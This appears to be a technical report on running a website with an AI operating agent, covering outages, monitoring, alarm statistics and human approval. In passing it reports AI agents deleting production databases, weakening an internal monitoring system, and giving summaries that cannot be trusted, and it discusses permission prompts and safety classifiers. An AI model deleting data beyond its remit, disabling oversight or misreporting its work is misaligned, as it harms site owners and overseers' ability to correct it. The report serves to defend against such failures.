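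The second change was meant to save customers money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude normally keeps this reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit. An operating agent that waits several hours between alerts could easily trigger the bug, and would then repair a database while repeatedly losing its reasons for the steps it had already taken.

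Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them ran only inside the company, so its staff were not using quite the same product as its customers. The bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because each request made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. An owner who tracks tokens per task might have noticed this before any task failed.

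The third change added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's usual evaluations showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, which revealed a drop in quality.

Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API was unaffected, so agents that called the models directly with their own software avoided all three problems. Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, were affected.

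LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for having "silently degraded" Claude Code for seven weeks before explaining why. Customers waited seven weeks for the full explanation, but "silently" does not fairly describe the first change, and none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April. In both 2025 and 2026, though, users' complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic's own tests did not initially reproduce the problems they reported.

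Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. It runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and plans longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. It also retested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the reviewer would catch.

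### Nine hours without an operator

OpenAI's Workspace Agents failed, and the cause was clearly not bad luck. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that run on OpenAI's computers, can start on a schedule and keep working while their owners are away. OpenAI's examples are office jobs such as weekly reports, but a company could lose an agent that runs its systems in the same way.

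On 11 November 2026, OpenAI announced a "full outage" in *Unable to start new Workspace Agent runs* (2026). According to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notices, it lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes, from 22:50 UTC to 08:32 UTC the next day. OpenAI posted updates only at those two times, and did not give a cause or say whether runs already in progress could continue.

APIStatus.watch detected the outage within a minute of its stated start, whereas Anthropic's routing bug lasted 30 days before the company fixed it. But an owner in London who relied on a scheduled overnight run might not have noticed the outage until morning, because an agent that fails to start doesn't send a report.

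Shorter failures are common. APIStatus.watch counted 61 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, ten of them major or critical, and Sentivel's *Is OpenAI down?* counted 104 over a similar period. Many of these incidents would not stop an operating agent, because the counts include services such as billing and advertising.

### Fixed versions

Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model instead of always getting the newest one, so they can test a new version before switching. This is worthwhile, but it would not have prevented any of Anthropic's six problems, because in 2025 the provider's infrastructure made the answers of unchanged models worse, and in 2026 the surrounding software changed.

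The owner should therefore also pin the version of the agent's software where possible, and set options such as reasoning effort explicitly. Setting the effort to "high" would have avoided the first change of 2026. Pinning the version also makes a decline in quality easier to diagnose, because fewer things could have changed.

### Twenty test tasks a day

An owner can measure the operating agent by giving it tasks with known answers every day. Google tests its agents on real incidents every night, and the booking site can use invented ones. A program makes a copy of the site, removes an index or breaks a permission, and gives the agent the job of repairing the copy. A script that never changes then checks the result, because a language model judge might have got worse too. Some tasks should contain no fault, so that the right answer is to change nothing. The copy must have no credentials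 for the live site.

Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of 20 daily tasks, and its success rate suddenly falls to 85%. The expected number of failures rises from one a day to three, but a healthy agent will also fail three or more tasks on about 8% of days. The owner needs a threshold $c$ that separates the two reasonably well. After the fall, the chance that a given day reaches the threshold is

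$$q = \sum_{k=c}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.15^k\,0.85^{20-k}$$

and the average wait until the alarm is $1/q$ days. The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the average time between false alarms.

| Alarm rule | Average wait after the fall | One false alarm about every |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures in a day | 2.8 days | 2 months |
| 5 or more failures in a day | 5.9 days | 13 months |
| 8 or more failures in a three-day block | 4.3 days | 10 months |

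So with the most sensitive rule, the owner would notice the decline in about three days, though there is an 11% chance of no alarm in the first five days. The calculation assumes that the owner knows the normal success rate, tasks succeed or fail independently, the decline is sudden and lasting, and the checks are correct. For the three-day rule, it also assumes that the decline begins at the start of a block.

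The right rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If the site's gateway then requires approval for every change until someone has investigated, the sensitive rule is better, because its false alarms give the owner a day of extra work every two months.

Small declines would still go undetected. If the writing instruction of April 2026 had lowered the site's success rate from 95% to 92%, the sensitive rule would have taken two weeks on average to raise an alarm, but Anthropic reversed the change after four days. Recording the number of steps, errors and tokens per task can help, since all three rise when a model makes mistakes and corrects them.

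The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work, using the same model, settings, software and account. Most should start in separate sessions, because under sticky routing 20 tasks in a single session might all reach the same good server while the real agent is stuck on a bad one. At least a few tasks should sit idle for an hour before they continue, because the reasoning bug appeared only after an idle hour and tests run only in new sessions would have missed it.

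### A second provider

A second model from another company can take over when the first is unavailable or fails its tests. The owner has to give the backup the same daily tasks, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The backup should get write access only when it takes over, so that two agents don't change the site at once.

If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year, but that independence is doubtful. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, which also affected other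 companies that used the centre. No public evidence confirms a common cause. If two of the providers were down together for half an hour that morning, that exceeds the joint downtime expected over two years if failures were independent.

IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that Cursor had trouble too, although it offers models from several providers. A second provider helps only if the switch works and the second model is still available.

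Another option is to get the same model through a different cloud platform, which avoids rewriting the agent's instructions. This would have helped a great deal in 2025, when misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. Switching platforms would not protect against a flaw in the model itself.

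### A safe resting state

The site also needs a safe resting state in which it can run for a while with no agent making decisions. On the booking site, the last working version stays live, deployments stop, and fixed automation keeps making backups and restarting crashed programs. Alerts go to a person.

The owner has to plan for how long an outage may last. If log files fill 2% of the disk every hour, an outage as long as OpenAI's would fill almost 20% of it. A disk that is 85% full when the agent goes down would run out of space in seven and a half hours, so the resting state needs either more free space or a fixed rule that deletes old logs.

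An agent can also lose access to its model halfway through a repair, perhaps after taking one of two servers out of service or opening a firewall port for a test. Each temporary change should therefore have an expiry time, after which fixed code reverses it unless the agent has renewed it. The agent should split changes that are hard to reverse, such as those to the structure of a database, into steps that each leave the site working. For example, it can add the discount column first and deploy the code that uses it later, because the old code ignores the column.

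Some faults make it unsafe to keep every function running. If a fixed check finds that two guests have booked the same cottage for the same night, and no agent or person is available, the site can stop taking bookings for that cottage and keep taking them for the others.

A small program can detect when to enter this state by regularly giving the agent a trivial job, such as copying a number from one file to another. Checking only that the model responds is not enough. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* describes a user's November 2026 report that ChatGPT answered messages normally while its Work mode could not read or create simple files. OpenAI's status page listed no incident that day.

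When the agent returns, it should check the site again before acting, because its old plan may no longer fit. AWS had this problem when a delayed program overwrote DynamoDB's newer addresses with outdated ones.

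## How the failures were noticed, and what to monitor

In each incident below, the operator was an AI agent, a fixed program or a team of engineers. The time to notice is measured from when the harm began.

| Incident | What the operator could change | From cause to harm | Who noticed first | Time to notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent: everything in the owner's hosting account | 9 seconds | The founder | Within 10 minutes | All data after about two days, according to the host |
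| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent: a live environment, through an engineer's role | Not published | Not published | Not published | Service back after 13 hours |
| Cline, February 2026 | Agent: comments on issues and, through a shared cache, the release job | 58 days | An outside monitor; a researcher had reported the weakness almost seven weeks earlier | 14 minutes | Clean version after 8 hours; users had to remove OpenClaw themselves |
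| Moltbook, January 2026 | Whoever ran the site: its code and database settings | Apparently none | Outside researchers | About 3 days | Tables closed; no word on replacing the exposed tokens |
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | Fixed programs: the service's DNS records | None | AWS, by unknown means | Not published | Complete after 28 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Fixed program: a file on every edge server | 23 minutes | An automated test | 3 minutes | Complete after 5 h 38 min |
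| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Fixed program: customers' internet addresses | None | Engineers, from errors on a company website | Under 50 minutes | Complete after about 5 hours |
| Anthropic's servers, August 2025 | Engineers: how requests reach the models | None | Users | Days for users, weeks for Anthropic | Routing fixed after 30 days; earlier answers stayed bad |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Engineers: the software around the models | None | Users | Some time in March | All three changes reversed by 20 April |
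| OpenAI Workspace Agents, November 2026 | Nothing, because new runs could not start | Not published | An outside monitor, or OpenAI itself | Within a minute | Service back after 9 h 42 min; missed runs unknown |

In most of these cases, the harm began with an operation that the system accepted as valid. Railway's API received a working token, Cloudflare's servers received a file from a trusted program, and Moltbook's database received requests that its settings allowed. In the cases where the first observer is known, the agent or program that caused the harm was never the first to detect it.

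How quickly people noticed a failure depended mainly on how visible its effects were, and much less on whether an AI agent was involved. People noticed missing bookings and error pages within an hour, but open database tables and poor answers went unnoticed for days or weeks. Recovery also varied, because a deleted database can be restored in full, but nobody can take back a copied token. The table leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so its ten cases cannot show how long a typical failure lasts.

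### Signals outside the agent's reach

Some signals must come from systems the operating agent cannot change, because an agent that can edit its alarms can remove them by mistake. Suppose the booking site's alarm rules are stored with its code. An agent might delete a check that nothing else seems to use while tidying the code, or mute a noisy alert during a repair and never turn it back on. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI said that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during ordinary coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

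*Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses events and measurements that the system itself produces, from black-box monitoring, in which an external system interacts with the service and records the result. An agent with write access to the site's code can accidentally change the white-box signals, for example by rewriting a function that used to log errors. The owner therefore needs at least some black-box checks, run from an account with another provider that the agent has no credentials for. The agent may read the results and propose changes to the checks, but only the owner can make those changes. The correct answers that the checks compare results against, such as the $900 price of a discounted week, should also be stored in that account.

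Outside checks can be almost as fast as internal ones. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from many places, dates the start of Cloudflare's November failures to about 11:30 UTC, and Cloudflare's own automated test detected them at 11:31. Cloudflare gives two starting times, 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline, so its test took between three and 11 minutes to detect the failures. An outside monitor must not depend on the site's edge network, or it may fail at the same time.

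Internal monitoring can also worsen an outage. In November, Cloudflare's debugging systems attached extra information to every unhandled error, which used so much processor time that responses became noticeably slower.

*Failures and Fixes* also observes that monitoring systems may be less well tested and monitored than the services they watch. The owner can test an alarm by deliberately creating an error it should detect. For example, a program could put a wrong price on a dummy cottage listing once a week. If no alarm reaches the owner's phone, the monitoring is broken.

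### Synthetic transactions

A synthetic transaction is a scripted test that uses the live service as a customer would and checks the result. On the booking site, the script opens the test cottage's page, chooses seven nights and checks that the page shows $900. It pays with a test card, checks that the card was charged $900, waits for the confirmation email and cancels the booking. It also looks up a booking that it made the day before and did not cancel.

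This check would have detected the PocketOS deletion on its next run, because the previous day's booking would have been missing. The founder noticed within ten minutes anyway, but that was on a Friday afternoon. During Cloudflare's November outage, the script would have received an error page. It would also catch the booking site's double discount minutes after deployment, because the price would be $810 instead of $900.

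A script only tests the path it takes. Suppose it runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a fault affects a random 1% of bookings, the chance that at least one run hits it within a day is

$$1-0.99^{288} \approx 94\%$$

But the script will miss a fault that affects only cottages with a cleaning fee if the test cottage has none. A test card also leaves the real payment route untested, so the script should occasionally pay with a real card and refund the money.

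Cloudflare's November outage included a second failure that such a script might have missed. Sites on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software showed no errors, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots turned away real people. A test script is itself a bot, so the owner probably has to exempt it from those rules, and the exempted script would have completed its booking while guests could not.

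### Heartbeat checks

A heartbeat check sends an alert when an expected signal fails to arrive, so it works even when the program that should have reported the trouble is not running. For example, the nightly backup job sends a message to an outside monitor when it finishes. If no message arrives for 26 hours, the monitor alerts the owner.

How soon a stopped backup job must be noticed depends on how long the old copies are kept. Railway keeps each daily backup for six days, so if the job stops unnoticed, the last good daily copy is gone within a week. An alarm after 26 hours without a new backup leaves almost five days to repair the job, whereas an owner who checks the backups once a month could find none left. Weekly copies, which Railway keeps for 27 days, allow more time but can be missing up to a week of bookings.

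A heartbeat would also have revealed the OpenAI outage of November 2026 to an owner who relied on a Workspace Agent for a nightly task. If the agent normally reported by 02:00 UTC and the alarm was set to go off when the report was half an hour late, the owner would have known about the outage six hours before the service came back.

A bare "backup finished" message is not enough, because the booking site's backup job reported success while it wrote empty files. The account that receives the copy should measure the file's size, count its rows and send the message itself. This heartbeat message shows only that a plausible file arrived on time. A restore drill tests whether somebody can rebuild the site from that file.

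An owner also needs to know which accidents a backup covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's help forum, a customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked Railway to recover them as it had for PocketOS. The reply was that these are "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard applies to volumes deleted through its API. A heartbeat from Railway's backup system would have looked normal in both cases.

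### Data rules

Data rules are statements that should always be true of the stored records. A freshness rule limits the age of the newest record, a row-count rule limits how much a table may shrink or grow, and a rule on totals compares sums that should agree. A program with read-only access checks these rules every few minutes.

After the PocketOS deletion, a row-count rule would have failed at once. The freshness rule would have kept failing even after the founder, Crane, restored the old backup, because the newest booking was then three months old. A rule that compared paying customers with accounts would also have failed, since Crane had customers in Stripe who no longer existed in his database. He expected that mismatch to take weeks to clean up. Data rules can therefore show whether a recovery is complete, which an uptime check cannot. Cloudflare's oversized feature file would have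 exceeded a row limit, and a rule that scores must vary would have failed when every visitor scored zero.

Choosing the limits is harder on a small site. Suppose the booking site receives 12 bookings a day, at random times. The average gap is two hours, and the chance that a particular gap exceeds $t$ hours is $e^{-t/2}$. An alarm set to go off after 12 hours without a booking would give a false alarm about once a month. An alarm set to 24 hours would almost never be false, but a broken checkout could lose a whole day's bookings before anyone was alerted. Real bookings also drop at night and in November, so the limits need to vary with the time of day and the season. The synthetic transaction avoids most of this problem because it makes its own bookings instead of waiting for a guest to make one.

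Totals can also hide an error. If long stays bring in 30% of revenue and the double discount takes an extra 10% off them, revenue falls by 3%, which nobody would notice in an ordinary week. The rule has to compare what each guest paid, according to the payment provider, with a separate calculation based on the owner's price list.

### Access tests

An access test makes a request that ought to fail and raises an alarm if the request succeeds. The logged-out test would have revealed that Moltbook's database was exposed before the site launched. The booking site should run that test every hour and after each deployment, because an agent can loosen a permission during a repair without deploying anything.

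Credentials need testing too. Cline's team could have tested its old npm token with a harmless request, such as asking whose token it was. At PocketOS, a program could have tried each token on the developer's machine by asking the API for a list of live databases. The API would have returned the list for the token meant for web addresses, showing the founder that this token also gave access to databases.

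These tests cover only the tables, files and tokens on their list. A token that someone pasted into an unrelated file and forgot will not be on the list unless another program searches for it. An access test also cannot undo a leak or establish whether a stranger has already copied the data.

### An action log the agent cannot alter

The systems that carry out an agent's commands should keep the log of its work, because the agent's own summary is not reliable. The cloud provider's API, the database and the build pipeline each record who requested what and when, and send those records to storage in a separate account that the owner controls, where the agent cannot change or delete them.

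A few kinds of log entry should alert the owner immediately, including deletions, new credentials, changed permissions and disabled alarms. In the Cost Explorer and PocketOS cases, such an alert would probably have been the fastest signal, although it could not have prevented either deletion. At PocketOS, the entry would have shown that a token for managing web addresses had been used to delete a volume.

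The log becomes more useful when a program compares it with the live system. Rizwan describes how, after the Cline compromise, the team checked by hand whether every version of its editor extensions had a matching run of the release pipeline. This was weeks after the exposure began. A program that made the same comparison every five minutes would have flagged version 2.3.0 almost at once, because no pipeline run had produced it.

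A harmful action can look ordinary in a log. For example, the commit that introduced the double discount would appear as a routine change with passing tests. An agent may also act through a route that nobody records, such as a direct database login, so the database needs its own log. An empty log could mean either that nothing happened or that the connection broke, so the log also needs a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the connection still works.

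### Spending limits

An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without breaking anything. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) mentions a coding agent that kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours. At that rate, about $23 a minute, a limit of $50 a day would have stopped it after roughly two minutes. To enforce such a limit, the program that passes the agent's requests to the model has to count the cost as it arises.

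The owner can set an alert at twice the normal daily cost and a hard stop well above it. The alert might well have revealed the Claude Code bug that used up customers' allowances. An agent's legitimate workload is also highest during a serious incident, so the hard stop could interrupt a repair. It should therefore put the site into its safe resting state rather than leave the repair half done.

Spending is no guide to most other damage. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume was one ordinary request.

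### User complaints

Even large providers depend on people to report what their monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents. False alarms made up 6.6% of their reports, compared with 11.0% of those from automated monitors. The study attributes part of the gap to monitors adapted from other kinds of cloud service, so a provider with better monitors might rely less on people.

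User complaints also miss some failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared users' reports with the failures that cloud companies announced on their status pages. Users reported four of GitHub's five major failures, but many minor ones had no matching user reports. The paper suggests that companies announce what their internal measurements detect, while users report what they can see.

On the booking site, every complaint should go to a mailbox where the agent can read messages but not delete them. Otherwise, an agent that answers guests might mark a complaint as resolved when the refund never went through. A program can sort the messages, as Google's Detectr groups complaints, but on a site this small the owner can read them directly.

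Complaints revealed both of Anthropic's quality failures, but not Moltbook's open tables. Complaints can also be slow to arrive. If one in 20 affected guests complains, 59 guests must be affected before the chance of at least one complaint reaches 95%. At 12 bookings a day, that takes about five days, even if the fault affects every booking.

None of these checks measures whether the agent's decisions are getting worse, which requires the daily test tasks with known answers.

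### The false-alarm sum

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose the owner runs each of 20 checks every five minutes, which makes 5,760 runs a day. If 0.1% of runs on a healthy site fail by mistake, perhaps because of a lost network packet, the owner gets 5.76 false alarms a day. With one real incident a month, about 173 of every 174 alarms would be false, and the owner would soon stop reading them.

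The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only if the same check fails twice in a row. Let $n$ be the number of runs a day, $p$ the chance that a healthy check fails, and $r$ the chance that it fails again on the next run. The number of false alarms a day is approximately

$$A = n \times p \times r$$

If the errors are independent, $r$ equals $p$, and $A = 5,760 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.00576$, or one false alarm every 174 days. With one real incident a month, about 85% of the alarms would now be real.

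False failures are not independent if their cause lasts longer than five minutes. When the monitor's own internet connection is down for 15 minutes, every check fails two or three times in a row. If a false failure repeats 30% of the time, the owner gets 1.7 false alarms a day despite the rule. A shared cause also produces 20 alarms at once, so the monitor should combine alarms that start together into one message.

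The rule can delay real alarms too. During Cloudflare's November outage, good and bad files alternated, and a new one arrived every five minutes. If a share $f$ of the files is bad and the check runs once per file, the first failure takes $1/f$ runs on average. Two failures in a row take

$$\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{f^2}$$

If half the files are bad, that means six runs instead of two, or 30 minutes instead of ten. Early in the rollout, when perhaps a fifth of them are bad, the wait would grow from 25 minutes to two and a half hours.

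Repeating a failed check 30 seconds later from a monitor at a different provider works better. A broken connection at the first monitor would rarely affect the second, but a bad file that stays in use for five minutes would still be there for the second check nine times out of ten. The two monitors can still share a weakness, such as relying on the same DNS service.

Some alarms, such as one for a deletion in the action log, should go out without a second check. Checking again adds nothing, and waiting leaves the owner less time to undo the deletion. Alarms about deletions, access or spending should go straight to the owner, because the agent may have caused the problem. For a slow page, the agent can try to fix the problem before the owner is alerted.

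### What incident databases can show

Public incident databases contain real cases but not a representative sample of failures, so an owner cannot rely on them alone to decide which checks matter most. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a failure and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The people running the database then have to find the report and judge it relevant. Acute, dramatic cases that obviously involve AI are the most likely to be included.

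The chances of passing each filter multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a loud failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a silent one has a 50% chance. Then 53% of loud failures would reach the database, but only 1.6% of silent ones. If the database contained equal numbers of each, silent failures would actually be 34 times as common.

The evidence for this bias is mostly indirect, since nobody can count unnoticed failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, lists only two silent failures, and argues that teams fix loud bugs because their monitoring detects them. The two deletions on Railway show how much publicity affects which failures get recorded. The founder of PocketOS attracted millions of readers, and his case is in at least two public databases. Another user, antjanlaban, had deleted a live database with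 the same API command eleven days earlier, but that case seems to be recorded only in a support thread.

Incident databases built on media reports also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US stock market regulator, except Alphabet. That count reflects OpenAI's size and fame as well as its products, so it cannot show whose agent is safer.

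Halamish and Tokarev's study illustrates the problems with vendor counts. Both work for Cyera, which sells data security products. They collected 7,246 public records up to May 2026 and sorted them with the help of a language model, and the team reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases of damage by AI agents in companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

The 188 cases are useful as examples but unreliable as a measurement. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases, such as stranded robotaxis and failed trading agents, have little bearing on running a website. Three supposedly separate incidents each cost exactly $47,000, so they may be versions of one story. The study also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, though Abdelwahab had announced a full recovery a month earlier.

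Of the 137 cases of real-world damage, 65 involved deletion and 30 disruption, while only 23 (17%) were silent. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies under-report exposed data and poor access controls. An owner who set priorities by these numbers would protect against deletion and neglect silent failures such as wrong prices.

They also report a sharp rise, from 27 cases between January and November 2025 to many more from December onwards, and attribute it to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but the number of agents in use is unknown. If cases increased tenfold while use increased twentyfold, the risk per task would have halved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two further distortions in the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, and fewer once such incidents become routine. According to the paper, the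 second effect is probably much stronger.

Individual records also need checking. The OECD's automatically generated record of the PocketOS deletion lists car rental software under real estate. AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) is a copy of a blog post that retells the incident and adds that the outage affected one of two regions in mainland China, but identifies no first-hand sources. Several reports of one incident may therefore all be based on a single newspaper article.

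The records are also too thin to establish causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the agent's tools. To improve on this, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has mandatory fields for how each agent failed, and marks details as missing when the sources do not support them.

Aviation has a similar source, a NASA reporting system to which people in the industry voluntarily submit accounts. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, NASA states that nobody can use these reports to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend. The reports can still show that a particular kind of accident is possible, and an owner can use AI incident records in the same way. After reading about the agent that deleted 87 tables, the booking site's owner can delete a table in a copy of the database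 and see whether the row-count alarm goes off.

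## Which human checks are needed, and how often

An automated check finds only what it was set up to look for, so the booking site's owner still has to examine some things personally. This can be an approval, where the agent waits for a person to agree before it acts, or an inspection, where a person examines the action afterwards while the agent keeps working.

Requiring the owner to approve every change can prevent harm, but it makes the site depend on routine intervention. If a page breaks while the owner is asleep, it stays broken until the owner approves the repair. Weekly inspection does not create this dependence, because the site keeps running even if the owner skips an inspection. However, inspection only limits how long a failure lasts, and skipping one gives a hidden failure more time to do damage.

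### How people answer permission prompts

Many coding agents ask the user for approval before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the prompts.

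That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99 commands in 100 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 99% of them. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

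Anthropic compared the testers with its auto mode, in which a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison. The testers also worked in a made-up environment, and an owner might check a command more carefully if it affected their own guest records. But the owner would have to be several times as careful as the testers for approval to be a dependable safeguard. The classifier may also miss a command that sets a wrong price, because it does not look dangerous.

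Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, and a language model graded the harm.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different feature, but they had still read it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the individual requests, and an owner who demands approval for everything may be tempted to use that mode too. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production.

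### Review when output doubles

Reviewing a code change takes more thought than answering a prompt, but reviews also get worse when there are too many of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

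| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

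Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses defects and incidents. It would also miss a silent failure like the double discount, because nobody reverses a change like that until somebody notices the problem. The study also covers only one company, which had adopted AI enthusiastically and did not limit developers' spending on it.

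The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI-related repositories of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting by contributor removes the gap, so it may depend more on who submits a change than on whether AI wrote it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Among these co-written changes, those from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code that people wrote alone.

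Reviewers may also lack the information they need. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that several US banks had outages in November 2026, which a senator's spokesperson linked to badly implemented security patches. AI tools had found so many flaws that engineers were rushing to fix them. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

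### Actions that still merit approval

An approval is worth asking for if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a proposed action is disastrous, $h$ the probability that the person notices, $L$ the loss if they don't, and $c$ the cost of their time and the delay. The agent should ask when

$$q \times h \times L > c$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is disastrous, the owner notices 17% of those, as the fresh testers did, and each approval request costs $1 of the owner's attention. Asking before a deletion that could destroy $50,000 worth of records prevents an expected loss of $8.50. Asking before a restart that could at worst lose a $100 booking prevents an expected loss of less than two cents, so it isn't worth the $1. If the agent also asks about restarts and tires the owner until they notice only 5% of disastrous actions, asking before the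 deletion prevents an expected loss of only $2.50.

Human approval suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and able to do a lot of damage at once. Other controls work better for the rest.

| Action on the booking site | Can the owner undo it? | Frequency | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a program | Yes | Weekly | Entry in the action log |
| Deploy a tested code change | Mostly | Daily | Tests, and inspection afterwards |
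| Refund one guest | Not easily | Daily | A limit on the day's total |
| Send a message to every guest | No | A few times a year | Approval |
| Delete a table, a volume or a backup | Only from another copy | A few times a year | Approval |
| Give a credential more access | Yes, but not a leak that follows | Monthly | Approval |
| Change an alarm or the agent's own limits | Yes, if anyone notices | Monthly | Approval |

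An approval request should give the owner enough information to judge the action. A request that says only "Delete volume 7f3a?" is easy to approve without thinking. A better one includes the environment, the number of bookings stored on the volume, the date of the newest backup that somebody has restored successfully, and the result of a dry run. If the owner does not answer, the agent does not proceed.

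Amazon's retail business wants a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, but the booking site may have no second person to do this. Its owner can instead leave a deletion until the next morning, when finishing the task feels less urgent. The owner can also measure their own attention, as Anthropic's vendor did, by having a program send them a monthly fake request to delete the bookings table. The request cannot run even if approved. If the owner approves it, their other approvals probably provide little protection.

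### How long a silent failure lasts

Suppose the owner inspects the site every $T$ days, and each inspection has an independent probability $p$ of revealing a particular failure. A failure that begins at a random moment waits $T/2$ days, on average, for the next inspection. The owner needs $1/p$ inspections on average to find it, and every inspection after the first adds $T$ days. The mean delay is therefore

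$$\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For example, the owner might recalculate the prices of the seven latest bookings by hand every week. If one booking in ten is a long stay, the chance that at least one of the seven has the double discount is $1-0.9^7$, or about 52%. With a check every $T=7$ days and a chance of about $p=0.5$ that each check catches the error, the mean delay before the owner finds it is 10.5 days.

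About 5% of failures last more than 30 days, much longer than the mean. Four or five weekly inspections take place in the first 30 days of a failure, depending on when it begins. The chance that all of them miss it is one in 16 for four inspections and one in 32 for five.

This matters for backups, because a failure that corrupts records also corrupts every copy made after it began. The owner needs a copy from before that date. With the same weekly inspection, the risk of having none depends on how long the copies last:

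| Age of the oldest copy | Failures that last longer |
|---|---|
| 6 days | 57% |
| 27 days | 7% |
| 60 days | 0.3% |

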